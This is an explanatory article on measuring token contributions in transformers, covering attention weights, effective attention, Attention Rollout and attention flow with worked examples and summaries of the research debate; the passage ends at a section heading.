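# Attention weights, Attention Rollout, Attention Norm and Value Zeroing: measuring how much each token contributes to a transformer's representations

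## What does it mean for one token to contribute to another's representation?

A transformer is a neural network that processes text as a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks) and keeps a vector, or list of numbers, for each one. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and most large language models since have used some version of it. At first, a token's vector reflects only which token it is and where it stands in the text. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which recomputes every vector partly from the vectors of other tokens. After a few layers, the vector for "bank" will differ between a sentence about rivers and a sentence about loans.

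A token's representation is the vector a model holds at that token's position after a given layer. The numbers in the vector for "bank" don't show which part of them came from "river". To measure that contribution, we have to go back to the calculation and score a pair of tokens: the target token, whose representation we want to explain, and a token that may have contributed to it. Four widely used scores are raw attention weights, Attention Rollout, Attention Norm and Value Zeroing. They can differ considerably for the same sentence, largely because they include different parts of the calculation, so we start with the calculation.

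### One layer, step by step

A layer has an attention block, which moves information between positions, followed by a feed-forward block, which works on each position separately. Let x_i be the vector of d numbers that enters the layer at position i. The value of d was 512 in the original transformer and is 768 in the base version of BERT, a 2018 Google language model that features in much of the research on these scores.

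Attention starts by computing three shorter vectors from each x_i, a query, a key and a value:

q_i = x_i W_Q + b_Q

k_i = x_i W_K + b_K

v_i = x_i W_V + b_V

The matrices W and the bias vectors b hold numbers that the model learned in training, and they are the same at every position. To update token i, the model takes the dot product of i's query with the key of each token j (it multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results). A function called the softmax then turns these products into shares:

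α_ij = softmax_j( q_i · k_j / √d_h )

Here d_h is the number of entries in each query and key vector. The softmax raises e to the power of each scaled product and divides by the sum of these exponentials for the same target token, so the results lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1. Each result α_ij is token i's attention weight on token j. Vaswani and colleagues divided by √d_h to help training, because they suspected that vectors with many entries produce large dot products, which push the softmax into a range where it hardly responds to small changes in its inputs.

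Queries and keys affect the output only through these weights. What actually travels from one position to another is the value vector. The model multiplies each v_j by its weight, adds up the products, and multiplies the sum by one more matrix, the output projection W_O, which brings it back to d numbers. Since matrix multiplication distributes over addition, projecting each value vector first and summing afterwards gives the same result. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, used this fact to write the output of a single attention calculation as

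Σ_j α_ij f(x_j), where f(x) = (xW_V + b_V)W_O

Token j adds α_ij f(x_j) to token i, where f(x_j) is the transformed value vector of token j. The weight α_ij depends on how well the two tokens match, while f(x_j) depends only on token j.

A layer runs several of these calculations side by side, each with its own matrices, and each one is an attention head. The original transformer had 8 heads per layer and BERT-base has 12. In the 2017 description, the model joins the heads' results end to end and multiplies them by one large output matrix. Cutting that matrix into one slice per head turns the operation into a plain sum, the form that Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, adopt. With h numbering the heads, the output of attention at position i is

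Attn_i(x) = Σ_h Σ_j α^h_ij f^h(x_j) + b_O

The last term, b_O, is a bias vector that belongs to no token. Llama and several other recent model families do without such biases.

Next, the model adds the old vector x_i to the attention output, giving x_i + Attn_i(x). Because of this residual connection, the target token's previous representation contributes to the new one both directly, as x_i, and through attention, with weight α_ii. After the first layer, x_i already mixes information from several tokens, so it does not represent the original token alone.

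Layer normalization rescales a vector to a standard spread:

LN(u) = (u − m(u)) / s(u) ⊙ γ + β

where m(u) and s(u) are the mean and standard deviation of the entries of u, γ and β are learned vectors, and ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. Most open-weight language models released after 2023, among them Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek, use a simpler variant called RMSNorm, according to *Bug or Feature²* (2026). It divides by the root mean square of the entries and leaves out the subtraction of the mean.

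The feed-forward block comes last:

FF(z) = g(zW_1 + b_1)W_2 + b_2

The first matrix expands the vector, typically to about four times its length, and the second shrinks it back. Between them, the nonlinear function g acts on each entry; the original choice of g replaced negative numbers with zero. This block holds about two-thirds of a layer's parameters in models such as BERT and GPT-2, a decoder that OpenAI released in 2019. The block processes each position separately, but its input vector already contains material from several tokens. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps* that the block can strengthen some of that material and weaken the rest. A second residual connection runs around the feed-forward block.

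### A three-token example

This example of the attention step is small enough to work by hand. One head updates a target token C using A, B and C itself. A is a separator, a marker that BERT's input format places between stretches of text, and B is a content word. The vectors have two entries instead of 768, and there is no output bias.

| Token | Attention weight | Transformed value vector | Weight times vector |
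|---|---|---|---|
| A (separator) | 0.6 | (0.1, 0) | (0.06, 0) |
| B (content word) | 0.3 | (2, 1) | (0.6, 0.3) |
| C (target) | 0.1 | (0, 1) | (0, 0.1) |

The three products add up to (0.66, 0.4). Adding C's residual vector (0, 2), which is x_i in the equations, gives (0.66, 2.4). This calculation leaves out normalization and the feed-forward block for now.

### Encoders, decoders and encoder-decoders

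Which tokens can contribute depends on the kind of transformer. In an encoder such as BERT, each token's representation can draw on every other token, to its left or right. BERT was trained largely to fill in words that a mask token had replaced, and the context on both sides of the gap is useful for this.

A decoder, such as GPT-2, Llama or Qwen, produces text one token at a time and must not use tokens that come later. A causal mask enforces this by setting the score of every later position to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes the attention weight exactly 0. The first token can therefore draw only on itself, the second on itself and the first, and so on. The three-token example works for either kind of model, provided that C comes last.

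The original transformer had an encoder and a decoder. In German-to-English translation, the encoder processes the German sentence and the decoder writes the English one. Each decoder layer has an additional block, cross-attention, in which the queries come from the decoder and the keys and values come from the encoder's output. In this block, α_ij is the weight that English position i gives to German token j. Every English position can attend to all the German tokens, because the causal mask applies only to attention among English tokens. The residual connection still carries the English position's own vector, but the attention sum includes only vectors from the German tokens.

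### Normalization after the block or before it

The other difference between BERT and GPT-2 is where they apply layer normalization. Here z_i is the vector between the two blocks and y_i is the layer's output.

| | After the block (original transformer, BERT) | Before the block (GPT-2, most later decoders) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | z_i = LN(x_i + Attn_i(x)) | z_i = x_i + Attn_i(LN(x)) |
| Feed-forward | y_i = LN(z_i + FF(z_i)) | y_i = z_i + FF(LN(z_i)) |

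In the right-hand column, LN(x) means the model normalizes every token's vector before it computes queries, keys and values, so the transformed value vector is f(LN(x_j)). Models of this type normalize again after the last layer, just before they make a prediction.

The field moved from normalizing after each block to normalizing before it mainly because the latter makes models easier to train. Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, trained a German-to-English model with normalization after the block. It scored about 34 BLEU, a measure of translation quality, when the learning rate started very low and rose gradually, but only 8.45 without this warm-up. Models with normalization before the block trained well without warm-up. Everett (2026), in *Transforming Rank*, calls this placement canonical today. Some recent models normalize both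 before and after each block; Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Peri-LN*, give Google's Gemma 2 as an example.

The placement of normalization matters when measuring contributions. Normalization after the block rescales every vector that leaves it. If normalization comes before the block instead, the running sum that the residual connections carry from layer to layer is never rescaled, as *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) notes, and it can become very large. Kim and colleagues followed a model of 1.5 billion parameters through training and found that the variance of its vectors stayed roughly constant across layers with normalization after the block, but grew steeply with depth with normalization before it. In the latter case, a vector that attention adds in an early layer can change the representation a good deal, while one of the same length added near the top may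 hardly change it.

### A layer's output, the input tokens, the prediction

Even with every step written out, "contribute" can mean several things. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) discusses a model that receives the words "the key to the cabinets" and has to predict whether the next verb is singular or plural. The correct answer depends on "key", so "key" is called the cue word. "Cabinets" is plural and can only mislead the model. Suppose the model is a decoder, so it predicts the verb from the vector at the last position, "cabinets".

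A layer-wise score measures how much one token contributes to another's representation within a single layer. For example, it could measure how much the vector at "key" entering layer 5 adds to the vector at "cabinets" leaving layer 5.

But by layer 5 the vectors no longer represent single words. The vector at "to" may well have picked up information about "key" in layer 2, and if "cabinets" then draws heavily on "to", it could be receiving that information indirectly. Measuring how much of the original word "key" ended up in the vector at "cabinets" therefore requires an aggregated score, which traces contributions back through all the layers to the input.

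A token can contribute a lot to a representation and very little to a particular prediction made from it. To predict the next token, the model multiplies the final vector at "cabinets" by a matrix with one column for each token in its vocabulary, and a softmax turns the results into probabilities. "Key" may have changed that vector in many ways that don't affect the choice between "is" and "are", for example by shifting it towards the topic of furniture and locks. Ferrando and colleagues use the term input attribution for methods that estimate how much each input token contributed to a prediction. They note that researchers often build these estimates by aggregating layer-wise scores, which is one reason why contribution to a representation is easy to confuse with contribution to a prediction.

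The process by which one token contributes to another's representation is called context mixing. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023), by Hosein Mohebbi and colleagues, defines it as the property that, at each layer, information from the context can enter the target token's representation. All four scores are attempts to measure it.

### Blank-out, and why there is no direct ground truth

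An effect on the prediction is the easiest kind of contribution to test, because one can change the input and see what happens to the output. The usual procedure is blank-out. The experimenter replaces one input token with a special token that stands for an unknown word, runs the model again, and records how far the probability of the correct answer has fallen:

blank-out score of token i = p(correct answer | full input) − p(correct answer | input with token i replaced)

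The procedure then puts the original token back and takes out the next one, until every token has a score. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* reports an example in which BERT had to choose between "were" and "is" for a sentence whose subject was "pictures". The score for "pictures" was 0.99, meaning that the model lost nearly all its confidence in the right verb without that word.

Blank-out is useful, but it can't serve as the ground truth for judging the other scores. It measures only a token's effect on the prediction, not what happens in the layers in between. The replacement token also has its own queries and keys, which change the attention weights throughout the network, so the computation being studied is somewhat different from the original. When two words carry the same information, removing either one alone may change the prediction very little, even if the model used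 both.

There is no better standard because researchers, who can read every number inside an open model, have no agreed rule for dividing a joint result among its causes. In the three-token example, the sum (0.66, 2.4) splits exactly into four vectors, three from attention and one from the residual connection. Ranking the tokens requires turning each vector into a single number, and there are several reasonable ways to do that. The output of the feed-forward block has no such exact split. Suppose one token supplies 2 and another supplies −1 to an entry where the model replaces negative numbers with zero. The result is 1. The second token's contribution has two correct values, which answer slightly different questions. It is 0 if we measure what the token would produce on its own, and −1 if we measure how much it changes the result, which would be 2 without it.

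Some researchers have instead used gradients as the reference, measuring how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in each input vector. But different versions of this method disagree considerably with each other. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* states that no gold standard exists for what happens inside a model, and recommends tasks like the verb-number test, where the cue word is known in advance, so a low score for that word needs an explanation.

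## What do raw attention weights show, and why are they doubted?

The attention weight is the simplest of the four scores. A transformer already computes its attention weights, so the score needs no extra computation. For one head, the weights form a square matrix, and the row for token i lists i's weight on every token in the text. In the three-token example, the row for C is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), so A ranks first, B second and C last. To get a single score per layer, researchers often average the matrices of all the heads, which can hide a large weight in a single head. If one of BERT-base's 12 heads gives a word a weight of 0.96 and the other 11 give it 0, the average is 0.08.

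Attention weights show which tokens a head reads from and in what proportion it mixes their value vectors. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) used them in *What Does BERT Look At?* to study the 144 heads of BERT-base. For each word, they treated the word that received the most weight as the head's prediction of a grammatically related word. One head in layer 8 linked direct objects to their verbs correctly 86.8% of the time, compared with 40% for the best rule that always picks the word at a fixed distance, such as two places to the left. No single head did well on grammatical relations overall.

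Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026) note in *Contribution Weights* that reading off attention weights has become a standard way to study large language models, but they object that it neglects the value vectors. The first signs of a problem with the method came from BERT's separator tokens.

### BERT's attention to separators

Clark and colleagues ran BERT on 1,000 Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens, each with two separators. In layers 6 to 10, the separators got more than half of the attention, compared with about 1/64 if it were spread evenly. Heads in the early layers attended heavily to the marker that opens every BERT input, and heads in the last layers to full stops and commas. Large decoders often concentrate their attention similarly on the first token.

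Clark and colleagues proposed that attention to a separator is a "no-op", an operation that does nothing. The weights in a row must sum to 1, so a head with nothing useful to read still has to put its attention somewhere. In the head that links objects to verbs, for example, words that were not nouns, and so gave the head nothing to link, mostly attended to a separator. Separators might instead collect a summary of the passage for other tokens to read. Clark and colleagues doubted this because the separators in the heads concerned gave over 90% of their own attention to themselves and each other, and so gathered hardly anything from the words.

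As a check, Clark and colleagues calculated the gradient of BERT's error at filling in masked words with respect to each attention weight. From layer 5 onwards, where attention to the separators becomes heavy, these gradients were very small. This supports the no-op idea, but less firmly than changing the weights and measuring the effect would have. A small gradient guarantees only that a small change makes little difference, so a larger one, such as moving half of a head's attention from a separator to the words, could still matter.

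### The dispute over attention as explanation

Meanwhile, a broader debate had begun over whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. Most of the early experiments used recurrent networks, which read a text token by token and update a vector at each step. The network was usually a BiLSTM, which reads the text in both directions. A single attention layer then took a weighted sum of the resulting vectors, and an output layer made the prediction from that sum.

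Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that if the weights explain a prediction, changing the weights should change the prediction. They kept the trained network's vectors fixed and shuffled the weights among the words 100 times for each text. The output often barely changed. For one hostile film review, the median change was 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that would keep the output within 0.01 of its original value (0.05 for question answering), and in many cases found some. In the film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the substitutes highlighted "was", but the model's output was the same and strongly negative with both.

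Exceptions included the task of detecting diabetes from hospital records, where shuffling the weights did change the positive predictions, probably because those predictions depended on a few indicative words.

A second test ranked words by attention and compared that ranking with rankings by gradients and by the effect of leaving each word out. For film reviews, the rank correlation between attention and gradients was only about 0.37, where 1 means identical rankings. It rose to about 0.65 in a simpler model that processed each word separately before the attention layer. Jain and Wallace suspected that the recurrent network lowered the correlation, since its vector for each word may contain information from all the others.

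Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set an easier standard by asking only whether the weights identify which vectors entering the attention layer matter, wherever the information in those vectors came from. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1, and checked whether the predicted class changed. Removing the item with the highest weight usually had more effect than removing a random one. But in their recurrent models that attend to sentences, neither removal changed the predicted class for 84% to 90% of texts.

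They then removed items one by one, starting from the top of a ranking, until the prediction changed. A good ranking should need few removals. In every model whose vectors already mixed in context, ranking by gradients needed fewer removals than ranking by attention at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more. In models without such mixing, attention did about as well as gradients or better. This fits Jain and Wallace's suspicion, and it also casts doubt on attention weights in transformers, whose upper layers attend to vectors that are already heavily mixed.

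Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in August 2019 with *Attention is not not Explanation*. They accepted the poor correlations but objected to the swapped weights. A trained model computes its attention weights with parameters learned jointly with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace had bypassed those parameters and chosen new weights separately for each text, without showing that any model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a prediction can have more than one valid explanation, so finding a second set of weights doesn't refute the first.

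In their own experiments, again with BiLSTMs, they first forced all the weights to be equal. This hardly hurt performance on two news datasets, so shuffling the weights there could prove nothing. Next they trained complete models to copy the original's predictions while attending to different words. This worked, though the weights differed less from the original's than those made for one text at a time. Finally, they gave both sets of weights to a much simpler model that saw each word in isolation. The scores below are F1, a measure of classification performance with a maximum of 1.

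| Weights given to the simple model | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film-review sentences | Full film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| From the original model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the rival model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

Except on anaemia, the original weights were much better guides than the rival's, so they evidently pick out informative words. This doesn't show that the original model relied on those words, and Wiegreffe and Pinter conceded that their results should make people hesitate to treat attention as the one faithful explanation of a prediction. A score is faithful to the extent that it matches what the model computes. An explanation that only looks sensible to people is merely plausible.

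### How much of this applies to transformers

Jain and Wallace drew firm conclusions only about recurrent models. They also tried the transformer's dot-product formula for the weights and got similar results, but only in a single layer on top of a recurrent network. Serrano and Smith stated that self-attention and multiple heads might behave differently. In a transformer, attention itself mixes context over many layers, and a residual connection carries each vector past every attention block. Shuffling one row of weights before the output layer is therefore a poor guide to what shuffling would do in a transformer.

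Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022), in *Is Attention Explanation?*, reviewed the studies that followed, which still used recurrent networks more often than transformers. One of these studies, by Vashishth and colleagues (2019), found that whether attention weights explain a model's predictions depends on the task and the model. In recurrent classifiers that read a single text, attention acted as little more than a gate on each vector. In translation, in tasks that compare two texts, and in networks built on self-attention, altering the learned weights considerably reduced performance. The 2019 result that the weights can be scrambled with little effect therefore does not carry over to transformers in general.

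Other doubts do carry over. In an experiment described by Bibal and colleagues, Pruthi and colleagues (2020) trained several types of model, including BERT, on gender-biased data and penalized attention to words such as pronouns. The models kept using those words, but their attention maps no longer showed it. The correlation test, however, is now less convincing, because Neely and colleagues (2021) found only slight agreement among the standard explanation methods themselves. Disagreement with one of them is therefore weak evidence against attention.

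*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) judged that the debate had neither proved nor disproved that attention is interpretable. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) still calls the question contested, and extends the tests to decoders such as GPT-2 and Llama 3.2. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined instructions not to use a particular word. At the point of decision, the forbidden word received an average weight of 0.011 when the model failed to obey and 0.012 when it succeeded, while the words "Do not" received 0.006 in both cases. The weights showed how much attention these words received, but not whether the model would obey.

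### Different weights, same output

*On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) raises a mathematical objection that concerns transformers directly. The paper calls attention weights identifiable if the head's output determines them uniquely, and the weights for long texts are not identifiable.

Take one head and one target token in a text of n tokens. Write the target's weights as a row a, and stack the n transformed value vectors f(x_j) as the rows of a matrix T. The head's output is then aT. Now suppose there is a row of numbers u, not all zero, for which uT = 0. Adding u to the weights changes nothing:

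(a + u)T = aT + uT = aT

All such rows together make up the left null space of T. Each row of T comes from a value vector with d_h entries, where d_h is the head dimension, so at most d_h rows of T can be linearly independent. When n exceeds d_h, the null space therefore has at least n − d_h dimensions. BERT-base has a head dimension of 64, so for a text of 512 tokens, the weights can change in at least 448 independent directions without affecting the output.

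The three-token example is just long enough to show this, because each vector has two entries. Its null space consists of the multiples of (−20, 1, −1). Adding a hundredth of that row changes the weights from (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) to (0.4, 0.31, 0.09), but the attention output is still (0.66, 0.4).

However, the new weights sum to 0.8, and softmax weights always sum to 1. To keep the sum at 1, the entries of u must sum to zero. This adds one more condition, so the text must be longer than d_h + 1 tokens to guarantee a solution. The weights must also stay positive. Every softmax weight is above zero, so a small enough step keeps it there. Suppose the example had a fourth token D with the vector (1, 1), halfway between B's and C's. Then the weights (0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2) and (0.6, 0.19, 0.19, 0.02) both give (0.46, 0.4), although D ranks second in the first set and last in the second.

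Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* that a trained head could not have produced many of these alternative weights, because the weights have to come from queries and keys, which also have a limited number of entries. They trained a one-layer encoder on film reviews and built 1,000 random alternative sets of weights for each of a sample of reviews. All of these sets met Brunner and colleagues' conditions, but the head's queries and keys could not have produced any of them. However, a random search would be unlikely to find the special cases that queries and keys can produce. Bhardwaj and colleagues concluded that the weights can still be non-unique.

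Raw attention weights are limited as a measure of contribution because part of the set a head computes may have no effect on its output, and the weights don't show which part. They still aren't arbitrary, since a head computes one definite set of weights for a given input.

### Effective attention

Brunner and colleagues proposed removing the part without effect. They split the row of weights into a component that lies in the null space and a component at right angles to it, and called the second one effective attention:

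effective attention = a − (projection of a onto the left null space of T)

It gives exactly the same output as a. In the three-token example, it is about (0.013, 0.329, 0.071). The separator A drops from first to last, and the content word B now ranks first.

Similarly, in BERT, the middle-layer peak in attention to the separators disappeared on the Wikipedia passages that Clark and colleagues had used, as did the sharp peak on punctuation in layers 10 to 12. This adds to the gradient evidence for the no-op proposal, because most of the weight on the separators lay in the null space, where it could not affect the head's output.

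Effective weights need not sum to 1, and some can be negative, so they can no longer be interpreted as shares. In *On explaining with attention matrices*, Naim and Asher (2024) proposed a variant called efficient attention, which keeps the sum at 1 by removing only the parts of the null space whose entries sum to zero. Weights can still be negative. For example, if three tokens have the one-dimensional values 1, −1 and 0 and attention weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, their efficient attention weights are about 0.82, −0.15 and 0.33. Brunner and colleagues had considered a similar version but preferred their own because theirs removes everything that has no effect on the output. They also thought that the signs might carry useful information.

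A more practical weakness is that effective attention depends on the length of the text. Below 64 tokens, BERT's null space contained only the zero vector, so effective attention was identical to raw attention. A separator with a tiny value vector then keeps its full weight, however little it adds. In the example, if A's vector were (0.1, 0, 0.1) and B's and C's had a third entry of 0, the three vectors would be linearly independent and A's weight would return to 0.6. Attention Norm avoids this problem by measuring the length of the vector each token adds.

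## How does Attention Rollout trace attention back to the input tokens?

Attention weights connect positions, and above the first layer each position already holds a mixture of several tokens. So attention to a position is not the same as attention to the input token at that position. Abnar and Zuidema wanted to convert the weights between positions into scores for the input tokens.

Brunner and colleagues had used gradients to estimate how much of each BERT vector came from the word at its own position. The median share was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. In the last two layers, some other word contributed more than the position's own word in 30% of cases. The original word could usually still be identified, even though most of a typical vector came from other words. A trained linear map picked it out of the sentence for 93% of last-layer vectors.

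Abnar and Zuidema saw the effect on attention weights in a small encoder that they trained to predict whether a missing verb was singular or plural. The encoder had six layers of eight heads each and made its prediction from the final vector of a special classification token. It was right 96% of the time, but in the examples they plotted, its attention weights were almost uniform above layer 3, so it was hard to tell from them which word had determined the answer.

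### From attention matrices to rollout

The calculation starts by averaging the heads' matrices in each layer into a single matrix A, in which row i holds target i's weights. The next step accounts for the residual connection. If attention passed on the token vectors themselves, instead of transformed value vectors, the output of the attention block would be

X + AX = (A + I)X

Here the rows of X are the token vectors, and I is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Each row of A + I sums to 2, so Abnar and Zuidema halve it:

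Â = 0.5A + 0.5I

Attention Rollout multiplies these matrices together from the bottom layer up, placing each higher layer on the left:

R = Â_L ··· Â_2 Â_1

Row i of R contains each input token's contribution score for target i's representation after layer L. Each row sums to 1, as attention weights do, so the scores can be read as shares. Stopping the multiplication at layer 4 gives the scores for representations after layer 4.

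Each entry R_ij is the sum of the weights of all paths from target i in the top layer down to input token j. A path passes through one position in each layer along the way, and its weight is the product of the entries of Â for its steps. In a six-layer encoder reading ten tokens, 100,000 paths connect each target to each input token, but matrix multiplication computes their sum without listing them.

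Rollout can also score a single head. Abnar and Zuidema use that head's attention matrix in its layer and the averaged matrices in all the layers below, because the vectors that reach a head combine the outputs of every head in the layers below.

### Two tokens, two layers

Suppose an encoder with two layers reads two tokens, P and Q. The rows and columns are in the order P, Q, and the averaged attention matrices are

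A1 = [[0.8, 0.2], [0.4, 0.6]]

A2 = [[0.5, 0.5], [0.3, 0.7]]

Mixing in the identity matrix gives

Â1 = [[0.9, 0.1], [0.2, 0.8]]

Â2 = [[0.75, 0.25], [0.15, 0.85]]

and the rollout is

R = Â2 Â1 = [[0.725, 0.275], [0.305, 0.695]]

P's final representation has a score of 0.275 for the input token Q, the sum of the weights of two paths. The first path goes from P to P in the upper layer and then from P to Q in the lower layer, which contributes 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.075. The second goes from P to Q in the upper layer and then from Q to Q in the lower layer, which contributes 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2.

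The raw weights in layer 2 divide P's attention equally between the two positions, but rollout gives P a share of 0.725 in its own representation. Most of this share comes through P's own position, and 0.05 comes through Q's position, whose representation already included some of P after layer 1.

The identity matrix makes a large difference. Multiplying A2 by A1 without it gives [[0.6, 0.4], [0.52, 0.48]], which would mean that Q's final representation depended more on P than on Q.

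### Attention flow

Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which uses the same matrices but treats each entry as a capacity, the most flow an edge can carry. An input token's score is the maximum flow between it and the target, which a standard maximum-flow algorithm can find. A path can carry only as much as its lowest-capacity edge, so attention flow takes the minimum of the weights along a path where rollout takes their product. Paths that share an edge must also share its capacity, so in deeper networks their total flow can be less than the sum of their separate limits.

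In the two-token example, the flow between P's final representation and the input token Q is 0.1 through P's position plus 0.25 through Q's, or 0.35. The flow to the input token P is 0.75 + 0.2 = 0.95. The two scores sum to 1.3 because each flow is calculated separately using the network's full capacity, so they aren't shares of a total. In Abnar and Zuidema's examples, rollout concentrated on fewer tokens, while flow gave similar scores to a set of heavily attended ones.

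Flow also takes much more computation. Abnar and Zuidema calculate that rollout takes on the order of d·n² steps and flow d²·n⁴, where n is the number of tokens and d, in this case, is the number of layers. Doubling the length of the text multiplies these numbers by 4 and 16. The figure for rollout applies to tracing one target back to the input. Tracing all targets at once with ordinary matrix multiplication takes on the order of d·n³ steps. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025), in *Generalized Attention Flow*, timed the methods on a ten-word sentence. Raw attention took 0.12 seconds, rollout 0.15 and their version of attention flow 2.3.

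*Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2021) defends attention flow on theoretical grounds. It argues that flow scores within a layer are Shapley values and that rollout scores cannot be. In game theory, a player's Shapley value is its share of a joint payoff, calculated as the average amount it adds over all the orders in which the players could join. The proof uses one flow computed for the whole network and relies on the claim that blocking one token leaves the flow through the others unchanged.

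*Attention Flows for General Transformers* (Metzger, Siber and colleagues, 2022) gave a counterexample. Two tokens each have a capacity of 0.5 into the same position, which can pass on only 0.5. Either token alone could fill that outgoing capacity, so the amount one adds to the flow depends on whether the other is already included. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht added that a single flow for all the tokens often has many equally large solutions, so the scores depend on which one the algorithm returns.

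Metzger and colleagues avoid both problems by computing a separate maximum flow for each token. These flows are Shapley values, but only because a group's payoff is defined as the sum of its members' separate flows. Metzger and colleagues call this correspondence trivial, and it doesn't show that the flows match what the model computes.

### Do the scores pick out the words that matter?

Abnar and Zuidema tested the methods on 2,000 sentences from the verb-number task. For each sentence, they ranked the tokens by their scores for the classification token and compared this ranking with the one from blank-out. The table shows the average rank correlations.

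| Layer | Raw attention | Rollout | Attention flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| 3 | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| 4 | −0.09 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| 6 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

In the last layer, rollout and flow did far better than raw attention. But raw attention in the first layer, where every position still holds its own word, reached a correlation of 0.69. On this task, using the first layer's weights alone would have worked about as well as tracing attention through all six layers. The correlations also varied between sentences, with a spread of 0.24 for rollout in the last layer, so the difference between 0.71 and 0.70 is not meaningful.

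The fall from 0.69 to 0.32 in the first layer is odd, because the two scores differ there only by the identity matrix. Halving the weights doesn't change the order of the other tokens, so the fall must come from the classification token. Its score rises to at least 0.5, which puts it at the top of the ranking. A single token that doesn't represent a word can therefore change these correlations considerably.

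In the last layer, the correlation with gradients was 0.46 for raw attention, 0.54 for rollout and 0.61 for flow. Raw attention in the first layer had a correlation of 0.53, again about the same as rollout in the last layer.

The advantage over raw attention nearly disappeared when Abnar and Zuidema tested DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on 100 examples of sentiment classification. The last-layer correlations with gradients were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. They also tested BERT on filling in a missing "his" or "her". In "The author talked to Sara about [his/her] book", both rollout and flow gave more weight to the person who matched the pronoun BERT chose. In "Mary convinced John of [his/her] love", only flow did.

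Azarkhalili and Libbrecht later compared the methods on BERT models trained for five classification tasks. They masked the 10% of tokens with the highest scores, then 20%, and so on up to 90%, and averaged the fall in the probability of the model's original answer. A larger fall means the tokens with the highest scores mattered more to that answer.

| Task | Raw attention | Rollout | Attention flow |
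|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences (SST-2) | 0.348 | 0.322 | 0.371 |
| Full film reviews (IMDB) | 0.329 | 0.354 | 0.313 |
| Yelp reviews | 0.383 | 0.260 | 0.398 |
| Amazon reviews | 0.353 | 0.304 | 0.388 |
| News topics (AG News) | 0.301 | 0.249 | 0.352 |

Rollout did worse than raw attention on four of the five tasks. It also did worse on those four when the lowest-ranked tokens, which should matter least, were masked. So the large improvement on verb number doesn't carry over to BERT classifiers in general. The version of flow in the table includes a correction that makes its solution unique. A variant that multiplies each attention weight by its gradient did better than all three methods on every task, with falls of 0.398 to 0.498.

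Rollout is also popular for vision transformers, which treat patches of an image as tokens. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, applied it to a model that classifies defects on semiconductor wafers. They set pixels to zero in order of their scores and measured the area under the curve of the model's confidence, where lower is better. Rollout scored 0.211, against 0.432 to 0.525 for Grad-CAM, a gradient-based method, on three other models. However, the models differed as well as the methods, and the ranking reversed when they blurred the pixels instead.

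### What the calculation leaves out

Rollout would trace contributions exactly in a network that only averaged vectors with the weights in Â. A real transformer differs from this in several ways, which the earlier three-token example can illustrate. There, a single head updates C with weights of 0.6 on the separator A, 0.3 on the content word B and 0.1 on C itself. C's row of Â is therefore (0.3, 0.15, 0.55).

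Rollout gives the residual connection and the attention output equal weight in every layer. In the example, the residual vector is (0, 2) and the attention output is (0.66, 0.4), so the residual is well over twice as long. Researchers have since measured the real proportion, which varies between models and layers.

Rollout starts from raw attention weights and ignores the value vectors, so it gives the separator twice the score of the content word, although the separator adds only (0.06, 0) to the target and the content word adds (0.6, 0.3). This error carries up through the layers. All the entries of Â are also zero or positive, so paths can only add to each other, whereas in the model a vector arriving by one path may cancel a vector arriving by another. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) makes this criticism and observes that rollout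 often highlights irrelevant tokens.

Attention Rollout averages each layer's attention matrices across heads before multiplying the layers together. For two layers, this is the same as multiplying the matrices for every pair of heads, one from each layer, and averaging the products. Rollout therefore gives every pair equal weight, even if the head in the upper layer doesn't use the output of the head in the lower layer.

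**The rest of the layer.** Rollout ignores layer normalization and the feed-forward block, which can strengthen or weaken what attention has brought in.

Chefer and colleagues also objected that rollout gives the same scores for every class. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, it would highlight the same patches for "cat" as for "dog". This seriously limits its use for explaining predictions, but matters less for measuring what went into a representation, because the representation is the same vector whichever class is being explained.

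Abnar and Zuidema suggested that their many simplifying assumptions may be why rollout's stricter accounting was no more accurate than flow. They also warned that the causal mask in decoders would make both methods favour the earliest tokens, so both would need a correction.

### Rollout as a propagation operator

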